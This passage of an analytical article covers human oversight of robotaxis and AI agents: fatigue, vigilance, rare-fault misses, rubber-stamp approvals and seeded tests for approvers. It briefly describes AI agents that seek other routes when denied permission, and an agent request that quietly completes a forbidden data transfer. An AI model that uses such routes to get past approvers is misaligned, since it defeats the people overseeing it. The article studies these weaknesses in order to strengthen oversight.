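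Later research relaxes some of these assumptions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* describes previous work in which robots bid for a person's help, and the bids also reflect the value of learning how good that person is at the task. In the paper's own model, an agent can keep looking for the answer after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds one. A control room should likewise remove a request as soon as the robot resolves it, so that approvers don't spend time on problems that no longer exist.

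*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) assigns each failure to the person best able to fix it, while balancing the workload between remote and local helpers. Some fixes, such as picking a cable up off the floor, need a local helper. In *HELP* (2026), one person takes over robots remotely through a virtual-reality headset, while another walks the floor, resets robots and flags the ones that are about to fail. Together they supervise twelve robots. That is far fewer robots per person than at Waymo, but these people take control and collect training data instead of answering short questions.

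*HECTOR* (2026) describes the protocols and interfaces for supervising large mixed fleets as largely unexplored. It uses simulation to test a way for an operator to supervise such a fleet.

### One answer for many robots

In a blackout, hundreds of cars may send nearly the same request. Answering them all at once helps more than ordering the queue well, which only changes which cars wait longest. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's product director Chinmay Jain said the company can now send a message to the fleet in a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

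A mistake in a shared answer affects every car that receives it, whereas an agent who misjudges one junction for one car puts only that car at risk. Shared answers are therefore safest for facts that are the same for every car receiving them, such as "the power is out in this district". Whether a junction is clear must still be judged separately for each one. During the December blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, so a car that no longer requests help with dark signals must still detect an officer directing traffic.

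### Fewer questions

In the worked example, the average wait would fall from 10.9 minutes to almost nothing if cars drove for 22 minutes between requests instead of 10.

Each question also causes more total delay when other cars are waiting. An answer takes one agent 30 seconds, which sets back the whole queue by 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43 seconds. With 1,530 cars waiting, that is about 11 minutes of vehicle time. The agent's pay for those 30 seconds is trivial in comparison. A check may therefore be worth making at noon but not at 5 pm.

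Raising the threshold for asking during a surge follows from this logic, but surges tend to happen when street conditions are most unusual, which is when the robots' own judgment is least reliable. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was adapting them to its larger fleet. It may be right that many of the checks had become unnecessary, but the 7,000 successful crossings don't prove it, since an agent had approved an unknown number of them.

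### Reserve staff and parked cars

The remaining options are to have more people ready or to put fewer robots on the street. To keep up with 3,000 cars that each send a request after every 10 minutes of driving, Waymo would need at least 143 agents, about twice as many as it had on duty. To answer all 800 cars in the sudden surge within a minute, it would need 400. Most of those agents would have little to do on an ordinary day, and people on call at home could have done little to help with a surge that built up in less than an hour.

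A shared pool of agents reduces the need for reserves as long as demand surges at different times in different places. Jain told the March hearing that Waymo can add agents as demand rises, and that the agents' location had made no difference in December. But when cars in San Francisco occupy most of the pool, a car in Phoenix has to wait too.

Cummings, who studied the four simulated drones, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman argued that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

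Parking some of the cars early is cheaper than hiring enough agents for the worst hour. In the example with requests every 10 minutes, 70 agents can keep 1,400 cars moving, no matter how many more are waiting. The fan-out formula gives the total they can serve as 70 × 21 = 1,470 cars. The company could park the other 1,530 at the kerb without reducing the number of cars in motion, and those cars would then not be standing in junctions.

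In practice some waiting cars have passengers, and random variation would cause short queues even with 1,470 cars. Waymo told the hearing that it had not paused service immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. It could still have stopped accepting new trips in the affected district while existing ones finished. If it had done so when requests began to surge at about 5 pm, the cars would have started leaving the streets almost an hour earlier.

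## Fatigue, boredom and rare faults

Agents kept in reserve for a surge have little to do on most days, and long idle spells can dull their attention. When the surge comes, they may have more work than they can handle. People call both problems "fatigue", as they do the effects of lost sleep, but the causes differ. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a paper about drivers who use automation, distinguishes three types of fatigue. Passive fatigue comes from tasks that demand too little, active fatigue from tasks that demand too much, and sleep-related fatigue from too little sleep or from working when the body clock promotes sleep.

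Too much work and too little work lead to different mistakes. *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance* (Walocha, Schrank and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of professional air traffic controllers. High workload could make controllers miss sights and sounds in front of them or persist with a plan that no longer fitted, while low workload let their minds wander.

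A remedy for one condition can cause another. Suppose an agent serves 43 cars, roughly Waymo's ratio, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On a quiet night, when each car sends a request once every five hours, the agent works for about four minutes an hour. A manager could try to relieve the boredom by assigning four times as many cars, which raises the work to 17 minutes an hour. But if each car then sends a request once an hour in the morning traffic, the agent has 86 minutes of work an hour. Similarly, coffee helps a bored or sleepy agent through the night but can disrupt the next day's sleep.

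Changing the flow of requests does not help someone who has been awake too long. Aviation regulators limit pilots' flying hours for this reason. Work done before the checking starts also adds to fatigue. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes operators who search for underwater threats in data from autonomous vehicles. They first have to launch and monitor the vehicles, so they may be tired before they start searching.

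A company can avoid some night work by using centres in distant time zones. When it is 3 am in Phoenix, it is 6 pm at Waymo's centres in the Philippines, and the benefit of an alert approver probably outweighs the slightly longer network delay.

### Mackworth's clock

Research on quiet watching began during the Second World War, when Britain's Royal Air Force noticed that its radar operators missed many targets after a fairly short time on watch and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He built a dial with a pointer that jumped one step every second. About 12 times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it made a double jump, and the person watching had to respond. The session lasted two hours, and fewer than 1% of the jumps were double.

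Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals during a watch the vigilance decrement. Later studies have found it repeatedly, but their estimates of its timing differ. *Underload on the Road*, on partly automated driving, places most of the decline in the first 15 minutes and reports that performance then levels off. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

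Researchers agree less about the cause. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a review of its first 75 years, they still have no good agreement on how a person's alertness affects detection. Part of the difficulty, as *Beyond detection rate* explains, is that the detection rate can fall because people lose attention or because they become more reluctant to report a signal.

An approver's two error rates can help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose an approver starts a shift by rejecting 90% of unsafe proposals and 10% of safe ones, and an hour later rejects only 75% of the unsafe ones. If the approver still rejects 10% of the safe ones, they have become worse at telling safe proposals from unsafe ones. But if the false rejection rate has fallen to about 3%, a standard model of detection implies that the approver can tell them apart as well as before and has become more willing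 to approve proposals. A rest might help in the first case, while the second may need feedback about missed faults, which a company can give only if it discovers them.

Mackworth's result applies most directly to people who watch a fleet for trouble, as Zoox's team does between requests. It applies less directly to approvers, because his participants had to notice the signal unaided, while a robot announces its requests. But an approver who answers a long run of requests still has a kind of vigilance task, because the robot doesn't indicate which of its proposals is unsafe.

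### Rare faults

The rarity of unsafe proposals is a problem even for a rested approver. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that after many correct "no target" answers, people gave up each search sooner, often before they would have found a target.

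If approvers behaved the same way, their detection rate would fall as the robots improved. In 1,000 proposals, they would miss 35 faults if 500 proposals were unsafe and 3 if only 10 were. Missed faults would fall about twelvefold, while total faults would fall fiftyfold. A company that measures its approvers' detection rate on an early, error-prone robot would overestimate the share of faults they will catch later.

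Some of these misses may be errors in responding. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), asked 20 young adults to find tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. People without that key missed 10% of targets when half the displays contained a target, and 31% when only 2% of displays did. People with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

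This suggests giving approvers an undo button and having the robot pause before it acts on an approval. The pause would make the evidence older, so the robot would need to check its path again before moving. The experiment had only ten people in each group, though, and they answered in under three seconds on average.

Later work has confirmed that rare targets are hard to find, but it offers less support for a simple remedy. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, put the miss rate at 30–40% when targets appear in 1–2% of searches, and found that dividing up the displays did not help. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists studies that found the same effect with moving images, skin lesions and driving hazards. The driving studies are closest to an approver's work, though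 spotting a hazard differs from judging a robot's plan.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at did not reduce it. Filming the searchers improved detection overall but did not close the gap in detection between common and rare targets. Adding a second searcher gave mixed results. In the paper's first experiment, with 102 students, mixing known targets in among the real ones did raise detection.

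Changing the question also partly worked. The effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that looked most like the target, but it returned when they then had to say whether that item was a target. An approver's screen could similarly require them to pick the most worrying object in the picture before they decide whether the robot may proceed. The benefit might not last, because the approver still has to answer yes or no.

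Professionals also show this effect. The trade report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones into a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer. Becker and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the effect extends to trained radiologists. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that airport security officers show it too.

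Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier radiology experiment that found no significant effect on accuracy. They note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while baggage screeners spend 3 to 5 seconds on a bag. An approver who answers a yes-or-no question within seconds works at the baggage screener's pace, so fast approvals may be more vulnerable than slow ones.

The rarity of each kind of fault matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. Even if 1% of a robotaxi's proposals are unsafe, an approver will see a specific fault, such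 as a misread school bus signal, far less often.

All these miss rates come from laboratories, clinics, baggage screening and a game. No one in these experiments was approving a robot's actions, so the figures indicate a likely direction but not the miss rate at a robotaxi centre.

### Measurements on remote assistants

Walocha and colleagues studied people doing the work itself in a simulator. They analysed data from 37 people aged 22 to 31, after excluding four because of technical problems. All had the kind of engineering or technician's qualification that German law requires for technical supervisors of driverless vehicles, and 68% had experience of monitoring technical systems. The researchers do not describe them as working remote assistants.

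Each participant sat at six monitors and a touchscreen and solved three driving problems for simulated vehicles, with actions such as giving clearance or setting waypoints. To raise the workload, the researchers sometimes played a spoken digit every five seconds. Participants had to say whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that. The extra task raised the workload they reported and made them worse at assisting the vehicles.

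The researchers tracked eye movements, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and heart activity. Only skin conductance and pupil size differed reliably between workload levels. Skin conductance differed between working with digits and working without them, but not between the easy and hard versions. Pupil size differed between the hard version and the other two conditions. There was no reliable difference in heart rate, heart rate variability, blinking or eyelid opening, the last two of which can indicate tiredness. The researchers noted that the whole visit, at about two and a half hours, was probably too short to show fatigue.

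Remembering digits is also a poor imitation of work in a busy control room. Real overload may come from three cars needing help at once, or from a passenger complaining while the approver studies a junction. The experiment shows that extra mental work harms remote assistance and produces some physical signs, but it doesn't show how many requests an approver can handle before performance suffers.

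The study gives only a rough idea of how long people need to understand a scene. Participants took 32, 51 and 50 seconds on average to resolve the three problems, including the time to decide and enter an answer. The time they took to begin acting is closer to the time needed to understand a scene, and it increased under load. But everyone had practised the problems beforehand, so a real approver seeing a street for the first time may need longer.

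The experiment also didn't measure errors after switching between robots, since participants dealt with one vehicle's problem at a time. Colley and colleagues gave people several cars at once in their road works study, but they compared methods of giving guidance, not mistakes after a switch. An approver might carry over an assumption from one robot to the next. For example, after clearing a car to pass on a one-way street, they might forget to look for oncoming traffic on the next street. Numbering each request prevents an answer from going to the wrong robot, but it doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

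### Shorter turns and mixed work

Mackworth found that shorter working periods, breaks and feedback all improved performance on his clock test. These results support short turns for people who watch robots continuously, but they come from a radar-like task, not robot approval. The right length for a turn is also unclear. If most of the decline happens within 15 minutes, someone on a 30-minute turn spends the second half working at a reduced level.

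Very short turns lose more time to handovers, because each newcomer must learn which requests are open and why. A two-minute handover takes up about 7% of a 30-minute turn and 13% of a 15-minute one. Breaks also require extra staff. A company that covers them with overtime reduces boredom but leaves its staff less time to sleep.

Mixed work, such as alternating between answering requests and talking to passengers, gives approvers something to do without taking them off duty. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* tested a more elaborate version, which measured controllers' brain activity and adjusted the level of automation when their vigilance fell. Vigilance declined steadily under full automation, and the adaptive system counteracted the decline. The researchers call the work preliminary, and controllers handle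 a continuous flow of aircraft, unlike approvers who wait for isolated questions.

A robotaxi company could copy the idea by sending idle approvers questions that the cars would otherwise have resolved alone. This would keep the approvers active, but it would also make unsafe requests rarer. If one request in 100 is unsafe, adding 100 safe ones halves the unsafe share. The prevalence effect could then cancel some of the benefit of staying busy.

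### Fewer false alarms

People who receive many false alarms, as approvers can, tend to respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them, a pattern known as the cry-wolf effect. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes network security analysts in a similar position, sifting through large numbers of mostly false alerts. The toy-kitchen experiment by Karli and colleagues included a trigger that sent mostly unnecessary requests, but it did not measure how these affected the person answering.

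Removing false alarms reduces overload and makes the remaining requests more likely to matter. In John Deere's system, reviewers clear most false alarms before they reach the farmer, who then has a much better reason to look carefully at the messages that remain. But the reviewers see every false alarm, so they still face the rare-target problem.

A robot that asks for approval less often raises fewer false alarms, but it makes more decisions alone. The remaining approvers may also wait longer between requests. If a company halved the number of requests per robot and doubled the number of robots per approver, its staff would be as busy as before, and a larger share of the requests they handled would involve real problems. Doing both may be better than cutting requests alone, provided the robots can still recognise when they need help.

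### Monitoring the approver

Shi and colleagues include systems that monitor operators' fatigue among the possible safety measures for a control centre. Measurements by Walocha and colleagues give an idea of how accurate such a system might be. They trained software to recognise the three workload levels from skin conductance and pupil size. For people whose data had not been used in training, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

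The software's accuracy rose to 77% when it only had to distinguish work with the digits from work without them. But two-thirds of the data came from periods with digits, so software that always answered "extra workload" would have been 67% accurate. The researchers also scaled each person's readings to that person's own range, which a live system could do only with earlier recordings of the same approver.

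False alarms would be a bigger problem in a control room, where overload is presumably less common than in the experiment. The software recognised 83% of the periods with extra workload but wrongly flagged 35% of those without it. If approvers were overloaded 10% of the time and the software kept these error rates, only about one warning in five would be correct:

0.10 × 0.83 ÷ (0.10 × 0.83 + 0.90 × 0.35) = 0.21

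A supervisor who received these warnings would soon face the same cry-wolf problem as the approvers. Diverting requests automatically would also be risky, because a false warning would move work from an approver who was coping well to their colleagues. Counting each approver's requests and hours would probably reveal most cases of overload and overwork without sensors. Sensors would be more useful for detecting inattention during quiet periods, which these counts can't show, but the experiment did not test that.

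### Approving by phone during other work

A farmer who approves a tractor's actions by phone does not watch a screen continuously, so the vigilance decrement hardly applies. The main problem is interruption. Mackworth found that a telephone message during a watch could restore performance, but his participants had too little to do. If a request arrives while a farmer is repairing a pump, it takes attention away from the repair.

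The interruption can harm both tasks. The farmer may rush the approval after a glance at the picture to get back to the pump, or return to the pump and forget which bolt was loose. Shorter turns and rotation offer little help on a small farm, where there may be nobody free to take over. Long days at harvest can also make the farmer more tired.

The app can at least time its requests better. A tractor standing in an empty field can usually wait, so the app could hold a routine request until the farmer stops driving, or collect several into one message. It should send urgent requests immediately, such as when a person is near the machine. A "not now" button would let the farmer postpone an answer or pass the request to someone else instead of guessing. A line naming the field, the machine and the reason for the stop would leave the farmer less to remember. These measures are inferred from how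 interruptions work in general, and none of the studies of remote assistants above tested them on people in the middle of another job.

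## When approval becomes a rubber stamp

An approval is a rubber stamp if the person would have given it just as readily had the proposal been unsafe. Suppose a tractor stops and sends a farmer a picture of a patch ahead that could be a shadow or a ditch. A farmer who studies the picture and one who taps "yes" to get back to a broken pump may both approve, and if the patch is a shadow, both are right. But only the hurried farmer would also have tapped "yes" if it had been a ditch.

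A single approval doesn't show whether the approver would have rejected an unsafe proposal. Over many requests, this can be tested by comparing the detection rate (the share of unsafe proposals rejected) with the false rejection rate (the share of safe proposals rejected). If the detection rate is no higher, the approver isn't distinguishing unsafe proposals from safe ones, and the approvals are rubber stamps.

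### Speed, effort and agreement

The definition does not depend on how long the approver took, how hard they tried or how often they said yes. An expert who glances at each picture for two seconds but rejects 95% of unsafe proposals and 1% of safe ones is not rubber-stamping, though a manager who looked only at the time taken might suspect it. A new recruit is rubber-stamping if they study each picture for 40 seconds but cannot make sense of the scene, and reject 5% of safe and unsafe proposals alike.

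An approver who says yes to 99% of requests is harder to judge. Suppose 1% of the robot's proposals are unsafe. Someone who rejects 90% of the unsafe ones and 0.1% of the safe ones approves 99% overall, because the robot's proposals are usually safe. A colleague who approves everything because the robot is nearly always right will be right 99% of the time. That may be a sensible policy if the mistakes do little harm. But the colleague's approvals are still rubber stamps, and the company would get the same result sooner if the robot acted without approval.

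An approver can check carefully for one kind of fault and rubber-stamp another. They might reject nearly every path that runs into a wall, yet accept a wrong reading of a school bus's signals as readily as a right one. An average rejection rate across all faults would hide this difference, so a company needs separate rates for the faults it worries about most.

### The risk left among approved actions

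Three quantities determine how likely an approved action is to be unsafe: the share of proposals that are unsafe (p), the detection rate (D) and the false rejection rate (F). Unsafe proposals get through at a rate of p(1 − D), and safe ones at a rate of (1 − p)(1 − F). The unsafe share of everything approved is therefore:

p(1 − D) ÷ [p(1 − D) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

The table applies this to 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are unsafe.

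| Detection rate | False rejection rate | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Unsafe share of approvals | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 10 | 9,702 | 0.10% | 97% |
| 30% | 1% | 70 | 9,801 | 0.71% | 99% |
| 2% | 2% | 98 | 9,702 | 1.00% | 98% |

The approver in the last row is a rubber stamp. When D equals F, the terms (1 − D) and (1 − F) cancel and the formula reduces to p, so an approved action is as likely to be unsafe as one nobody checked. Rejecting 2% of proposals causes delays without making the approved ones any safer.

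The overall approval rate doesn't show who is catching faults. The rubber-stamping approver's rate of 98% is between those of the two approvers who do catch them, and a manager looking for suspiciously high rates would first question the approver in the middle row, who is one of those two. A good safety record can also mislead. If the robot improves until only 0.1% of its proposals are unsafe, someone who rubber-stamps them will have 0.1% unsafe among their approvals, the same as the best approver in the table had with the older robot.

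### Published acceptance rates

The most detailed public figures on how often people approve a machine's requests come from software agents that write and run code, not from robotics. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests to run a particular command but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents. Users can evidently say no, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether they approve commands out of habit or because most commands are harmless.

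Anthropic therefore also measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users reject about 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected safe prompts at about that rate, they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones early in a session, and barely did so after 50 prompts.

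One reason for caution is that Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where none of their own code was at risk. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

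Longer-term evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Written comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviews. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the code waited longer in a queue, so a long response time is poor evidence of careful review. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they could not measure whether the agents' code had improved, which would have made approving more of it reasonable.

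Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how often people approve unsafe requests and reject safe ones. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from a software agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send an innocently named file that contained the raw invoices. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of safe ones. A fuller screen repeated the user's original restriction, named the exact file and recipient, and stated in one sentence what the action would do. With that screen, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of safe ones, but the median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3.

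Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a fault costs. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, the fuller screen would stop about 31 more faults and cause about 580 more needless rejections. At the earlier example's $2,000 per fault and $50 per lost trip, it would save about $62,000 and cost $29,000, and it would also take 47 extra hours of staff time. If a fault cost only $200, the screen would lose money. These estimates use rates from an experiment in which half the requests were unsafe, and the prevalence effect suggests that people would miss more faults when faults are rare.

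The fuller screen probably helped mainly because it added information. With a plain list of the same facts in time order, people approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, and Hossain and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference between the list and the fuller screen.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes experiments that separate it from ordinary inattention. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

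The aid failed to mention six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none. They therefore caught about 35% of the wrong instructions, even though the evidence was on the same screen.

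The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so excessive faith in its accuracy doesn't explain their errors. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An approver who follows a good robot's suggestions may likewise make fewer mistakes overall while missing most of the robot's errors.

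The right remedy for rubber-stamping depends on its cause. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who know of it and follow the machine anyway. A larger picture might help an approver who hasn't looked at the cyclist beside the proposed path, but it won't help one who has seen the cyclist and assumes the car must have allowed for it.

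Experts can also be swayed by wrong suggestions from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was fictitious and its error rate was deliberately high, so losses in hospitals are unlikely to match these exactly.

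There is only weak evidence that showing people the machine's reasoning helps. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. Highlighting part of a picture can draw attention away from the rest. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments and found that explanations often made systems more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate.

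Romeo and Conti also report that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than a false alarm. For a remote approver, a missed target is the worse error to overlook. If a car wrongly marks a shadow as an obstacle, the approver can see the mark and question it, but if the car misses a child, the screen may show only a clear path.

Three of the 35 experiments found no evidence of automation bias, and in one of them people followed advice selectively, when it matched their existing stereotypes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. None of the experiments above involved approving a robot's movements, so their results can't be used to estimate a detection rate for a control room.

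### Why "yes" is the easy answer

Approvers also have practical reasons to agree. A company can measure how quickly they answer far more easily than how many faults they miss, and Waymo and Motional both track handling times. By that measure, approving an unsafe proposal in two seconds counts as good performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving decisions one by one degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume of work is high. In an experiment described by Romeo and Conti, people with less time for their final decision relied more on the AI's suggestion, while people who had longer to look before seeing the suggestion relied more on their own judgment.

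Approvers also see the consequences of wrongly rejecting a request far more often than those of wrongly approving one. Suppose an approver handles 200 requests a shift, 1% of them unsafe, and one in 50 unsafe approvals leads to visible harm. (The other 49 pass unnoticed because, for example, a pedestrian stops.) Someone who approves everything will see about one incident every 25 shifts. Someone who rejects 2% of safe requests will cause about four needless delays every shift, each with a blocked lane or an annoyed passenger. Approvers therefore learn from experience to say yes, even if they know they may be blamed when an approval goes wrong.

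Rejecting a request tends to create more work than approving it. The approver may have to give a reason or propose another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way when denied permission, so a rejection can lead to another request. Practitioners may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or a need to get on with their work, without trusting the agent any more than before.

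Some users stop answering approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of software agents mishandling files and found 80 in which users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. According to Anthropic's figures, 62% of its agent's users have at some point switched off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An approver in a control room usually can't switch off the requests, but tapping yes to all of them has nearly the same effect.

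Careless approvals do further damage when software learns from them. If John Deere's tractor stops at a ditch and a hurried reviewer labels the ditch a shadow, that label could enter the company's training data. Similarly, a robot that needs fewer permissions as its record of approvals grows could gain autonomy because busy people approved its requests without checking them.

### Seeded tests and the airport record

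A seeded test is a request with a known right answer, mixed into real work to measure an approver's detection rate. A robotaxi company could take a recorded street scene, add a proposed path that cuts across a cyclist, and send it to an agent as an ordinary request. The system must keep the agent's answer from reaching any vehicle. Anthropic's experiment had a similar safeguard, since it changed only the text that the testers saw and nobody could run the dangerous command.

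Airports have used this method for years. Threat Image Projection places pictures of weapons or bombs in the X-ray images of real passengers' bags and records whether the operator reports them. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required airports to send the results to a national database. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that software problems and the lack of automatic uploading had left the data incomplete, with some airports failing to report in fiscal years 2009 to 2014. GAO also found that TSA officials did not systematically analyse the results for national trends that could guide training.

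TSA also tests whole checkpoints by sending people through with hidden items. Good Morning America reported that in one round, screeners failed to stop undercover teams 95% of the time. Results from another round two years later were better but still poor. According to Defense Daily, GAO found that one TSA office's covert tests produced good data, but another office could not ensure the quality of its results. Outsiders can rarely compare detection rates over time because the government withholds the figures, as it did in the public version of a 2017 GAO report.

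The airport record shows that seeding can work at scale, but also that an organisation can run it for years without learning much from it. A control room has an advantage because its requests and answers already pass through one computer system, which could store every result automatically. It should also copy both kinds of airport test. Seeded pictures test the approver, but only a staged hazard on a closed course shows whether the robot requests approval, whether the camera view is good enough and whether the robot-side check catches a mistaken approval.

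### Why 29 tests are needed

A few successes prove little. An approver with a detection rate of exactly 90% has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% chance of catching three seeded faults in a row. To support a claim of at least 90% detection with 95% confidence, a perfect score must be so unlikely for a 90% approver that it would happen less than 5% of the time:

0.9²⁸ = 5.2%

0.9²⁹ = 4.7%

So the minimum is 29 faults without a miss. Engineers who inspect aircraft and spacecraft parts for cracks use the same number. Koshti (2017) writes in *Optimizing Probability of Detection Point Estimate Demonstration* that NASA normally uses a set of 29 flaws of the same size to qualify special inspection procedures.

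An inspector who misses one of the 29 can get a second chance. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* describes a procedure in which the inspector is then given 17 more flaws to find and passes by finding them all, for a total of 45 out of 46. On its own, a score of 45 out of 46 supports 90% detection at 95% confidence. But the second chance raises a borderline 90% inspector's probability of passing to about 7%, so the confidence in the whole procedure is closer to 93%.

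Good approvers will also often fail the test. Someone with a true detection rate of 98% has only a 56% chance of catching all 29 seeded faults, so a failure doesn't show that an approver is incompetent. It is much easier to identify a bad approver than to certify a good one. Someone who detects 90% of faults would miss three seeded faults in a row only once in 1,000 times, so three straight misses are strong evidence of a problem.

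The main drawback of certification is the time it takes. If one request in 100 is a seeded test and an approver handles 200 requests a shift, 29 tests take about 15 shifts. ASTM stresses that the 29 trials must be independent and involve the same type and size of defect, so ten kinds of fault would need 290 tests, or 145 shifts, and the approver's skill could change in the meantime. NASA avoids testing every inspector for common inspection methods. *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) explains how to test a sample of inspectors and work out the flaw size that most qualified people would find. A robotaxi company could similarly certify a type of request and a screen design by testing a sample of its staff, then give each person a few seeded tests to check for serious lapses.

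An approver who rejected every request would pass the 29-fault test, so the company must also measure false rejections. Parker and colleagues include places without flaws for this purpose. In a control room, ordinary requests can serve the same purpose if nearly all of them are safe, although someone has to review a sample of the rejections to see which were justified.

Seeding also makes faults less rare, which counteracts some of the prevalence effect. Telling approvers immediately when they miss a seeded fault gives them feedback that real work seldom provides. But the tests take up time when the queue is long. If a company suspends them during a surge, customers wait less, but the company loses its only measure of how approvers perform under pressure.

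### Judging before seeing the proposal

If operators tend to follow the robot's suggestion, a designer can hide it until the operator has given their own view. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who saw the AI's suggestion first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another experiment, people accepted wrong advice less often when the design made them think before relying on the AI, for example by asking for their own answer first. They found those designs more demanding and preferred the ones that protected them less.

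Having people judge before they see the AI's advice has drawbacks besides unpopularity. In a medical study covered by the same review, showing the advice first improved diagnostic accuracy, although it also misled doctors when the advice was wrong. Doctors who judged first sometimes kept their own opinion despite good advice, or trusted the AI too much after its advice matched their judgment.

For a question of fact, an approver can judge before seeing the robot's answer in almost no extra time. The screen can show the question "What is the marked patch?" with the options "ditch", "shadow" and "cannot tell", without revealing which the tractor has rated more likely. Judging a manoeuvre first takes much longer, because the approver would have to work out a path before seeing the robot's, and drawing a path was the slowest method in the road works study by Colley and colleagues. The delay also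 means that the approver decides on older evidence. A company might therefore hide the proposed manoeuvre only in a random sample of requests, and compare the answers with those given when the proposal was visible.

### A second reviewer

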